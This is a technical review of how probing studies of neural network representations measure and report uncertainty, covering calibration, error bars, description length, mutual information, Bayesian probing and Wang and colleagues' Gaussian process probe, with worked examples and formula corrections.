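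Comparisons of accuracy or AUROC also depend less on how the probe is built and trained than comparisons of calibration do. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar trends. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for analysing tissue images, replaced linear probes with small neural networks and found similar AUROC rankings, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.85, which means that more than nine in ten pairs of models kept their order. Comparisons of calibration were much less stable, and one of the benchmark's findings about calibration reversed under a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Researchers who want results that don't depend on such settings have a good reason to prefer a ranking measure.

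Some popular probes don't produce probabilities. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes and outputs an input's signed distance from it. A mean-difference probe subtracts the average representation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and measures how far an input lies along the resulting direction. Turning either distance into a probability takes an extra step, such as fitting a logistic regression with the distance as its only input (Platt scaling). This can't explain the early studies, though. Alain and Bengio, Tenney and colleagues, and Hewitt and Liang all used probes that output probabilities, but mainly reported scores based on the final answers.

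### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

No published survey seems to count how often probing papers report each measure. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it reviews how researchers evaluate measures of a language model's uncertainty about its own answers. The papers below are examples, so they can't show how common each practice is. Many of them report AUROC, but their error bars measure very different things.

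Some error bars show variation across random seeds, which fix choices such as a probe's starting weights. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy, F1 and AUROC, with the standard deviation over three seeds shown on its AUROC curves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses five seeds for its classification experiments. For a linear probe, such an error bar may mean little even if it is narrow. Logistic regression has a single lowest training loss, which thorough training reaches from any starting weights, so the seed hardly matters unless it also changes the data.

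In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 seeds for each design. The gap in test error between a typical seed and the best seed was small for a simple linear probe (0.064 versus 0.061) but much larger for one of the more complex designs (0.076 versus 0.022).

Kramár and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their error bars mean. For each design, they kept the seed that did best on validation data. The 95% interval shows how much the test error would vary if they trained another 100 seeds and chose again. They also prompted Gemini models to do the same job, and the intervals for those models, shown in the same chart, instead reflect the limited number of test examples.

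The intervals for the probes leave out the uncertainty from the test set, which can be large for a single type of input. The false-positive rates on harmless conversations with several turns are all multiples of 1.64%, which implies that the test set had 61 of these conversations. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 7 of them (11.48%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22% for its true false-positive rate.

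*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over five cross-validation folds. Each fold tests a probe on one-fifth of the data after training it on the rest. Both the training and test examples change from fold to fold, but any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the standard deviation only partly reflects how much AUROC would change with a new training sample.

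A bootstrap interval shows how much a result varies when the researcher repeatedly redraws the data at random, with replacement, so its meaning depends on what the researcher redraws. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* redraws concepts in some experiments and prompts in others. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) redraw whole language models in *Legible Failures*. They gave 16 models a list of paired words, asked about one pair, and tested whether a probe could find the right answer when the model got it wrong. Among the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, the probe beat a baseline of 12.5% by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6. This interval helps show whether the result would hold for similar models, but not how reliable the probe is on any one of the 14.

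A paper may also report error bars for only some of its results. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether probes could rank questions by how consistently a model would answer them. Its results table gives error margins for ranking accuracy on two of the three datasets, and none for the correlations.

Conference rules now encourage more careful reporting. The checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes a question on whether authors give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main claims. It also includes an instruction to state the source of the variation, such as the initialisation or the split between training and test data.

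Papers that measure calibration sometimes leave it to an appendix. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) puts its calibration curves there, and they show that its probes usually underestimated the stakes of a conversation compared with GPT-4o's judgements. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) also reports calibration in an appendix, although its results were good, with expected calibration errors of 0.010 or less. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports calibration more prominently, next to AUROC. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for AUROC and measures calibration error before and after correcting the probe's scores, to test whether the raw scores can serve as probabilities.

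Calibration comes closest of these measures to showing how far to trust a single prediction, but it is an average over many inputs. A probe that is well calibrated on its test set may still have no basis for its prediction on an input unlike anything in its training data.

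## Did earlier probing methods measure uncertainty at all?

Several earlier probing methods did measure uncertainty, but for a whole dataset rather than for single inputs. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, "none of these probing methods offer measures of uncertainty". This is too strong as worded, because the methods they had just listed include description length and mutual information, which both rest on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The statement is more accurate if it refers to the two values that their own probe gives each input, one for how much evidence the probe has and one for how fuzzy the label is. No earlier probing method seems to have reported both for a concept of the researcher's choice, although some had nearly everything needed to do so.

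### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the true label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

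Bob has no trained probe at the start, because training one takes labels. The *online code* gets around this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block. They train again on both blocks, and so on. The total is

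L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their representations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

The table gives an invented example with 16 words and two representations. The labels are clear-cut in both, but the pattern is easier to learn from the first. For simplicity, the probe gives every true label in a block the same probability.

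| Words | Easy pattern: probability | Bits | Hard pattern: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 16 words gives each true label a probability of 0.95 with either representation. Both representations have the same final accuracy and cross-entropy, but the first needs far fewer bits because its probe needed fewer examples to learn.

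Fuzziness also makes the code longer. Suppose people split 88 to 12 on every word for some concept, and a probe on a third representation finds the right probabilities after two words. Each later label adds 0.53 bits to the code on average, for an expected total of 9.4 bits. A codelength of about 9.5 bits can therefore come from a sharp concept that is hard to learn or a fuzzy one that is easy to learn.

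Voita and Titov divide the total codelength into two parts. They calculate how many bits all the labels would take with the fully trained probe, subtract this from the total, and treat the remainder as the bits needed to describe the model. This remainder is 8.3 bits for the hard pattern and 0.9 for the fuzzy concept. For the dataset as a whole, this separates slow learning from spread in the labels, but it gives no value for a single word and can't show whether the spread comes from people's disagreement or from a representation that merges different words.

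Voita and Titov's method gave more reliable comparisons than accuracy did. They tested it on the part-of-speech task and random control tags from Hewitt and Liang's study of selectivity. On ELMo's embedding layer, which ignores context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's other two layers also changed with the random seed, while their codelengths stayed clearly apart in all five runs.

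Their second method, the *variational code*, includes the probe itself in the message. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution:

L = KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ)

Here α is the prior distribution over the weights θ, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The KL divergence measures how much β differs from α. Training picks the β that minimizes L, and this β approximates the posterior. This distribution could therefore have given a range of probabilities for each word, but Voita and Titov reported only the codelength, the accuracy and the size of the trained probe.

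Codelength also depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that if a representation leaves any uncertainty about the labels, the total codelength grows without limit as examples are added. Dataset size can also change which of two representations ranks higher. They compare a representation that holds a noisy copy of the label with one from which a probe can work out the label exactly, but only after many examples. The noisy copy has the shorter codelength on small datasets and the longer one on large datasets.

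Their remedy, *surplus description length*, subtracts the unavoidable cost:

surplus = Σᵢ [expected loss after i examples − H(y|x)]

This leaves only the bits due to learning and to anything the representation has lost. Researchers don't know H(y|x), the entropy that remains once the input is known, so Whitney and colleagues have the user choose a tolerance and count only the loss above it. If H(y|x) were known, the surplus would even distinguish the merged case from the divided case, because it would keep growing by 0.72 bits per word in the merged case but ever more slowly in the divided case.

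### Mutual information and usable information

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T|R), which appeared earlier as H(y|a), is the aleatoric uncertainty that any probe faces, averaged over the dataset. Computing it takes the true label probabilities p, which nobody has. A researcher can only measure the cross-entropy of a probe q, and this contains a second term:

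H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + average KL(p‖q)

The second term is the probe's own error, which may come from too few examples or a probe of an unsuitable form. This error is never negative, so the cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if half of all words are fruits and a probe's cross-entropy is 0.72 bits, the representation carries at least 0.28 bits of information about whether a word is a fruit. But the 0.72 bits could come entirely from spread in the labels, entirely from the probe's error, or from any mixture of the two. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex, because it has the smallest error.

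One earlier study compared BERT with a control that keeps only the identity of each word. BERT can't contain less information than the control, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is. Yet the estimated difference can be negative, and the study had no remedy for this. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages.

H(T|R) is the average of an entropy defined for each vector, and any probe that outputs probabilities can estimate that entropy. But the estimate depends only on the probability, so it can't distinguish fuzziness from lack of evidence.

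Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, but is of little use to a reader who can't decrypt it. With this example, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, motivate a measure that depends on a chosen family V of predictors:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

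H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log-loss that a predictor in V can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example of subject-verb agreement, the mutual information is 0.97 bits, which is the full entropy of a 60/40 split. The usable information for logistic regression is zero, because its best fit does not depend on the representation.

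Xu and colleagues also prove how far an estimate from N examples can be from the true value. With a probability of at least 1−2δ, the error is no larger than

4ℜ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities, and ℜ (the Rademacher complexity) is larger for more flexible families and usually shrinks as N grows. The bound does measure epistemic uncertainty about a score, but loosely. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and log-probabilities between −5 and 5, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, while a yes-or-no concept contains at most 0.69 nats of information.

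Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the idea to single examples, using fine-tuned language models rather than probes. Their pointwise measure is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where g′ is a model that sees the input and g is one that doesn't. If g gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and g′ gives it 0.25, the value is −1 bit, so the model would have done better without the input.

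Low values have several causes. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammaticality test were mislabelled. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) gives highly ambiguous, low-scoring examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset with many annotations per item. An input unlike the training data could also score low. The measure applies to single inputs, but it combines labelling errors, fuzziness and lack of evidence in one number, and computing it requires the label.

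Both lines of work continue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length probes, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on Xu and colleagues' definition.

### Two Bayesian frameworks

Ordinary mutual information describes what someone who knew the true probabilities could learn from a representation. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead consider an agent that has to learn the probabilities from data. The agent starts with a prior over the probe's weights θ, updates it on a dataset d of N examples, and predicts by averaging over the posterior:

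p(t|d) = ∫ p(t|θ) p(θ|d) dθ

*Bayesian entropy* is the average of −log p(t|d) over labels drawn from the true distribution, where p(t|d) is the probability an agent gives label t after seeing data d. *Bayesian mutual information* is the amount by which the representation lowers this entropy. It is zero when the agent has no data, and it can become negative if the representation makes the agent's predictions worse.

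If some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities, the entropy has two parts:

H_θ(T|d) = H(T) + I_θ(T→Θ|d)

The first part is the spread in the labels, and the second is the entropy added by not yet knowing the true probabilities. So a probing paper had already separated fuzziness from lack of evidence two years before Wang and colleagues' paper. Suppose half of all words are fruits, and the agent begins by treating every possible proportion of fruits as equally likely. After seeing one word, a fruit, it gives the next word a 2/3 chance of being a fruit. Its Bayesian entropy is 1.08 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the spread in the labels and 0.08 bits from not knowing the true proportion.

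A researcher can't calculate these parts from a probe alone, because both depend on the true probabilities. The second part also measures actual error rather than doubt. If the agent sees ten words and five are fruits, it predicts 1/2 and its error is zero, even though its posterior is still wide. Pimentel and Cotterell discuss a version that uses only the agent's beliefs, which is common in active learning (choosing which examples to label next). Applied to the weights and a single input's label, this version is a standard measure of lack of evidence. They preferred their own because it is tied to the true distribution.

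In this framework, surplus description length also equals the information that a dataset gives the agent about its weights. Pimentel and Cotterell show that this surplus goes to infinity if the weights are continuous, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Whitney and colleagues, by contrast, describe it as bounded.

A neural probe's posterior has no simple formula, so "A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing" replaced it in experiments with its single most probable set of weights. This discards the information about how uncertain the weights are. The paper tested probes trained on datasets of increasing size in four languages. When the probes had few examples of English grammatical dependencies, Bayesian mutual information was negative for BERT and similar models, because the probes overfitted the models' large vectors. It stayed positive for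 the simpler fastText word vectors.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use Bayesian methods to ask which pairing of a representation R and a type of probe P best explains the labels. Their score is the *model evidence*, the probability of all the labels averaged over the probe's prior:

p(π|τ,R,P) = ∫ p(π|f) p(f|h,P) df

Here π stands for the labels, τ for the texts, h for their representations and f for the probe's outputs. A flexible probe can produce many patterns of labels, so it spreads its probability more thinly. For example, a rigid probe might give every word a 50% chance of being a fruit, while a flexible one might treat every proportion of fruits as equally likely. If four words are all fruits, the evidence is 1/16 for the rigid probe and 1/5 for the flexible one. If only the first two are fruits, the evidence is still 1/16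 for the rigid probe but falls to 1/30 for the flexible one.

The figure of 1/5 is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, where each factor is the probability that the flexible probe assigns to a label after seeing the earlier ones. The negative logarithm of the evidence is therefore an online codelength with one word per block. It combines the spread in the labels with the extra codelength that arises while the probe is still learning.

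Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found more evidence for random vectors than for trained representations. They also found that fastText beat BERT on every word-level task in Turkish, and that linear probes were rarely the best choice for tasks about words and grammatical dependencies.

Evidence can measure confidence in a comparison. If two pairings seem equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of their evidence gives the odds between them. These odds soon become extreme. An average advantage of 0.001 nats per word adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 words, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Even extreme odds don't show whether either pairing is any good.

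Immer and colleagues came close to measuring uncertainty for single inputs. They approximated the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution, which they could have used to compute the spread of predictions for any word. They also mentioned a Gaussian process probe as an option, two years before Wang and colleagues introduced theirs. But they reported only average log evidence for whole datasets.

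### How many examples does a comparison need?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied the uncertainty in a comparison between two probes. Their researcher runs both on a small pilot dataset and records the accuracies R₁ and R₂. The aim is then to find a training set large enough to bring each probe within |R₁−R₂|/2 of the best accuracy its type can reach, because smaller errors can't reverse the order. The required number of examples n comes from

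|R₁−R₂|/2 = √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n)

where |F| is the number of different probes that the weights can express and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the chance that the guarantee fails. In one test they compared BERT with a copy that they had damaged by training it briefly on scrambled text. The task was to detect whether two words in a sentence had changed places. A pilot gap of 13 percentage points led to a recommendation of about 22,000 training examples.

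The recommendation is based on a calculation error. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, and each can take 2³² values. Zhu and colleagues calculated the number of possible probes as 2³² × 769, but the correct number is 2³² to the power of 769. With that number, the same formula gives a requirement of nearly 8 million examples.

Their simulations don't depend on this count and are more useful. They estimated *power*, the chance that a statistical test detects a real difference. The usual target is 80%. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

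| Comparison | Accuracy gap in the pilots | Test examples needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and its damaged copy, swapped words | 9 to 15 points | 256 were enough |
| BERT and GloVe (older word vectors), verb tense | 1 to 5 points | 4,096 were enough, 1,024 were not |
| Linear and small neural probe, swapped words | 1 to 2 points | 16,384 were not enough |

A few hundred test examples can be enough to detect a large difference between models but far too few to detect a small one. The training sets were four times as large as the test sets. The pilots gave inconsistent estimates, and for BERT and GloVe the recommended training set ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between these two models, but their results are also compatible with a difference too small to detect.

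### How far the 2023 statement holds

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from work on the reliability of neural networks. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) fits a probability distribution to one layer's activations for each class that an image network predicts. For a new input with activations z, it measures epistemic uncertainty as −log p(z), which is high if the activations are unusual, and aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted class given z.

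These are two separate values for a single input. But the classes are the network's own predictions, so the values indicate how far to trust its output, not whether the network represents a concept such as fruit. Replacing those predictions with concept labels would produce a concept probe. Its epistemic value would still be imperfect, because a fruit may have unusual activations for reasons unrelated to being a fruit.

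| Method | What it reports | Uncertainty it reflects | Separate values for one input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length (Voita and Titov) | Bits needed to send the labels | Label spread plus cost of learning | No |
| Mutual information (Pimentel and colleagues) | Information about the label, at least | Label spread plus the probe's error | No |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | Information that a family of probes can use | Label spread as that family sees it, with an error bound | No |
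| Pointwise information (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | How much the input helps to predict its label | Fuzziness, lack of evidence and labelling errors combined | No, one value |
| Bayesian mutual information (Pimentel and Cotterell) | Information that an agent gains from limited data | Both kinds, separate in theory for a dataset | No |
| Model evidence (Immer and colleagues) | Probability of all the labels | Both kinds combined, plus odds between pairings | No |
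| Power analysis (Zhu and colleagues) | Chance of detecting a difference | Limited test data | No |
| Activation density (Postels and colleagues) | Unusualness of activations and entropy of the output | Both kinds | Yes, but for the network's own output |

The 2023 statement is literally wrong about description length and mutual information, the two best-known methods on Wang and colleagues' list, but it holds for both as a claim about separate values for single inputs. The list leaves out the two Bayesian frameworks, which come closer than anything on it. It also omits the significance test that came with TCAV, a 2018 method based on concept activation vectors. Wang and colleagues do use an ensemble of bootstrapped linear probes as a baseline, which they credit to the TCAV paper, and such an ensemble can also supply both values. Probing research already had the Bayesian tools, and the new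 step in 2023 was to use them to report both values for each input.

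## How does a Gaussian process probe measure its own confidence?

A Gaussian process probe (GPP) keeps a distribution over linear classifiers, whereas an ordinary probe keeps only the best-fitting one. It measures its confidence on each input by how much the classifiers that are still plausible disagree. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and showed that it recovers label noise they had added to images. But its confidence depends on two numbers the user sets by hand. No published study seems to have used it to probe a language model for concepts.

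### A single representation

Let g be the probability that an input with representation a gets a positive label. GPP treats g as unknown and starts from a *Beta distribution*, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to g^(α−1)(1−g)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β).

The prior is Beta(ε, ε). If ε is 1, every value of g is equally likely. Larger values of ε favour a g near 0.5, and smaller ones favour a g near 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 in their tests, which puts about 64% of the probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. Under this prior, labels are probably clear-cut, and both labels are equally likely.

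A positive example at a adds s to the first parameter of the distribution, and a negative example adds s to the second. In an ordinary Bayesian update, s is 1. Wang and colleagues call s the "strength" of an observation and set it to 5, so each example counts as five.

| Labels seen at this representation | Distribution of g | Mean | Expected label entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
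| One positive | Beta(5.1, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| One positive, one negative | Beta(5.1, 5.1) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The last column is the entropy the label would have if g were known, averaged over the plausible values of g. For Beta(α, α) it equals ψ(2α+1) − ψ(α+1), where ψ is the digamma function.

The mean of g is 0.5 both with no labels and with one label of each class. With no labels, g is probably close to 0 or 1, so anyone who learned g could predict the label almost perfectly. With one label of each class, g is probably between 0.35 and 0.65, so even someone who knew g exactly could not reliably predict the label.

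### From one representation to all of them

If every representation had a separate Beta distribution, labels for plums would give no information about cherries. GPP links these distributions with a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a *kernel* k(a, a′) gives the covariance between the values at a and a′. If the covariance is high, learning the value at one point also narrows down the value at the other.

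Beta distributions aren't normal, so the method needs a conversion, which Wang and colleagues take from a 2018 classification method by Milios and colleagues. If t_α and t_β are independent draws from Gamma(α, 1) and Gamma(β, 1), then t_α/(t_α+t_β) follows Beta(α, β) exactly. The method replaces each Gamma distribution with a log-normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The logarithm of t_α is then normal:

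f_α ~ N(log α − v/2, v), where v = log(1/α + 1)

The same holds for f_β, and g can be recovered from the difference:

g = 1/(1+e^(−f)), where f = f_α − f_β

GPP puts one Gaussian process on f_α and another on f_β. Both start with the constant mean log ε − v/2, and both need a variance of v at every representation to match the prior, so the kernel must satisfy k(a, a) = v. The kernel that does this is

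k(a, a′) = v(a·a′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1))

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The formula in the published version has ‖a‖ in place of ‖a‖², which must be a slip. With that formula, k(a, a) would equal v only for vectors of length 0 or 1, and for a vector of length 10 it would be 9.2v.

Apart from the factor v, the kernel is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors after a 1 has been appended to each. This makes f a linear function of the representation, scaled by its length:

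f(a) = √v (w·a + b) / √(‖a‖² + 1)

Each draw of w and b from the prior defines a linear classifier whose boundary is where w·a + b = 0, so GPP is a linear probe with a posterior over its weights. Wang and colleagues justify the linear form by noting that each unit in a network's next layer also computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

### The update

Training takes one calculation, with no iterative fitting. GPP treats a positive label as a noisy measurement of both latent functions. For f_α, the measured value is log(ε+s) − v′/2, with noise variance v′ = log(1/(ε+s) + 1). For f_β, the measured value is the prior mean, with noise variance v. A negative label swaps these values and variances between the two functions. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, v is 2.40 and v′ is 0.18.

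If A is the list of training representations, K the matrix of kernel values between them, N_α the diagonal matrix of noise variances and y_α the list of measured values, the posterior mean and variance of f_α at a new representation a are

μ_α(a) = μ + k(a, A)(K + N_α)⁻¹(y_α − μ)

k_α(a, a) = v − k(a, A)(K + N_α)⁻¹k(A, a)

where μ is the prior mean. The formulas for f_β are the same with the labels swapped. The mean of f, μ_D, is the difference between the two means, and its variance, k_D, is the sum of the two variances.

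After a single positive example, the probe's prediction for any other input depends only on the cosine similarity c between that input and the example. The mean of f is 4.69c and its variance is 4.80 − 3.43c².

| Cosine with the positive example | Average of g | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 3.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.80 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 1.37 |

For an input at a right angle to the example, the probe returns the prior, as it should. For an input that points the opposite way (last row), it returns a confident negative, with as little variance as for the example, although it has no examples there. This happens because GPP uses only linear classifiers, and a linear classifier that is positive on one side has to be negative on the other.

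For the same reason, the variance can be low far from any training example. Each example reduces the variance along its own direction, so once a large training set covers every direction many times, the variance is low for every input. A few dozen examples are far too few to do this in a space of several thousand dimensions.

### Episteme, alea and judged probability

GPP reports three values for each input. Two of them, "episteme" and "alea", take their names from a psychology framework by Fox and Ülkümen. In that framework, a rational person with little knowledge gives probabilities near 0.5 and moves towards 0 or 1 only as their knowledge grows.

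- *Judged probability* is the average of g: E[g(a)] = E[1/(1+e^(−f(a)))]. The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce values outside the range from 0 to 1.
- *Alea* is the expected label entropy from the first table: E[−g log g − (1−g) log(1−g)]. It is meant to measure fuzziness.
- *Episteme* is the negative entropy of the distribution of g itself, −H[g(a)]. It is meant to measure how much the probe knows. For GPP, H[g(a)] = ½ log(2πe k_D) − μ_D − 2E[log(1+e^(−f))].

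Without data, alea depends only on the prior, so it means little until the probe has evidence. It starts at 0.13 nats under a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, 0.50 under a uniform prior, and 0.67 under Beta(10, 10), which favours values near one half. A researcher who read the 0.13 as a finding would conclude that the concept is sharp, when the prior had only assumed so. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the judged probability should match the true fuzziness of a label only when episteme is high.

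Episteme also has a problem, because the entropy of a continuous distribution is low whenever the distribution is concentrated anywhere, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) is concentrated at both ends. The table compares the exact Beta distributions with GPP's Gaussian versions at a single representation.

| | No labels | One positive, one negative |
|---|---|---|
| Judged probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alea, exact Beta | 0.13 | 0.65 |
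| Alea, Gaussian version | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Episteme, exact Beta | 6.26 | 0.49 |
| Episteme, Gaussian version | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Variance of f | 4.80 | 0.31 |

With exact Beta distributions, episteme falls from 6.26 to 0.49 when the first two labels arrive, even though the probe has more data. It rises in the Gaussian version, but only because that version matches the prior poorly and puts much less weight near 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues mention that users can adjust a parameter to get a closer match, but a close enough match would make episteme fall in the Gaussian version too.

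The GPP paper acknowledges part of this. A footnote calls Beta(0.1, 0.1) "more informative" than a uniform prior, and the paper says that low episteme indicates an unfamiliar input if the prior is uninformative. To detect unfamiliar inputs, it uses the variance of f, which starts at its maximum and can only fall as labels are added. The documentation for *GPax*, the Google Research code library that contains GPP, also recommends using this variance.

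Another option is to subtract alea from the entropy of the judged probability. This gives the mutual information between the label and g, the measure of lack of evidence mentioned in the previous section. With exact Beta distributions, it falls from 0.56 to 0.05 nats after the two labels, as it should with more evidence. Wang and colleagues describe episteme as having the same form as this quantity, but episteme should rise with more evidence, and with the exact prior it also falls.

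### Can GPP recover known label noise?

The main test used 3D Shapes, the synthetic images of coloured shapes. Wang and colleagues used the colour-only network, the shape-and-size network, and a third network trained on 64 combinations of colour, size and shape. When the labels were clean, GPP ranked images about as well as an ordinary linear probe, with a similar number of examples. Any advantage must therefore come from its measures of uncertainty.

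To test those, they probed the third network for colour concepts after relabelling positive training images at random. Each positive image kept its label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the correct answer for every image was known. The training sets ranged from 2 to 128 images. For comparison, they used an ensemble of 100 logistic regression probes, each trained on a bootstrap resample as large as the original training set. The spread of the 100 answers served as a distribution over classifiers.

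GPP's judged probabilities correlated better with the true ones at every training size. The difference was clearest when the true probability was 0.5. With more examples, GPP's judged probabilities clustered around 0.5 and its alea rose towards the correct 0.69 nats. When no labels had been changed, its alea fell towards zero.

With eight or more examples, the ensemble became confident in wrong predictions. It gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and the other half a probability below 0.2. These average roughly 0.5, but nearly every prediction was far from 0.5, so the ensemble's alea was low where it should have been at its maximum. Its epistemic uncertainty also appeared lower after two examples than after eight.

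The likely cause is overfitting. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit randomly changed labels perfectly, so each of the 100 probes learns the noise in its own sample. The samples overlap heavily, so many of the probes learn the same noise and make similar predictions. GPP avoids this because its update treats every label as a noisy measurement. A stronger penalty on the weights would also have made the logistic probes' predictions less extreme, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying one. The experiment is good evidence against bootstrapping weakly penalized linear probes on a few noisy labels, but it doesn't show that only a Gaussian process can do better.

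Evaluating GPP by correlation also favours it, because correlation ignores consistent bias, which GPP's update has. Suppose all the training labels come from inputs with the same representation. As labels accumulate, the mean of an exact Beta distribution would approach the true share of positives. GPP's judged probability ends up too close to one half, because GPP treats a positive label as a precise measurement of f_α and a negative label as a vague one.

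| True share of positive labels | GPP's judged probability with unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 |

These values follow from the update equations with ε = 0.1 and s = 5. Their correlation with the true shares is 0.99, so a test based on correlation would barely detect the error, though a calibration curve would show it clearly.

Even perfect estimates would show only how mixed the labels are near a given representation, not why. The experimenters added the noise to the labels, but a network that confuses clear-cut inputs, as in the merged case, could produce the same data for the probe.

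### The olive and the rabbit

The table adds alea to the results that Wang and colleagues report for their two motivating concepts.

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive as a fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Olive on a tree as a "blicket" | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The paper notes that the 57% matches the human figure of about 60%. How impressive this is depends on where the training labels came from, which the paper doesn't describe. If the labels already had the human split, the probe only reproduced the split it was trained on.

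Wang and colleagues describe GPP as very uncertain about the blicket, but the blicket row reports a probability of 91%, which on so little evidence is close to what they call irrational in the bootstrapped ensemble. The row's episteme of 0.49 also can't be the negative entropy in their definition, because any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.91 has a negative entropy of at least 1.41. The reported values must be on some other scale, so they can't be compared with values calculated from the formula, although the order of the two rows is still plausible.

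The settings can explain the 91%. The table gives the exact Beta mean for an input with the same representation as a single positive example.

| Prior | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.86 |

A uniform prior with a strength of 1 comes closest to matching the confidence of the person who is 60% sure after seeing one blicket. Wang and colleagues advise users to plot the distributions for different settings and choose ones that suit the task. That is reasonable if the user has a clear idea of how sharp the concept is, but users are often trying to find out whether it is sharp.

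Strength also affects the probe's confidence directly. After five positive and five negative labels at one representation, the exact Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.15 with a strength of 1 and 0.07 with a strength of 5. If the ten labels are independent, 0.15 is correct, and the usual strength of 5 makes the probe look more than twice as certain as it should.

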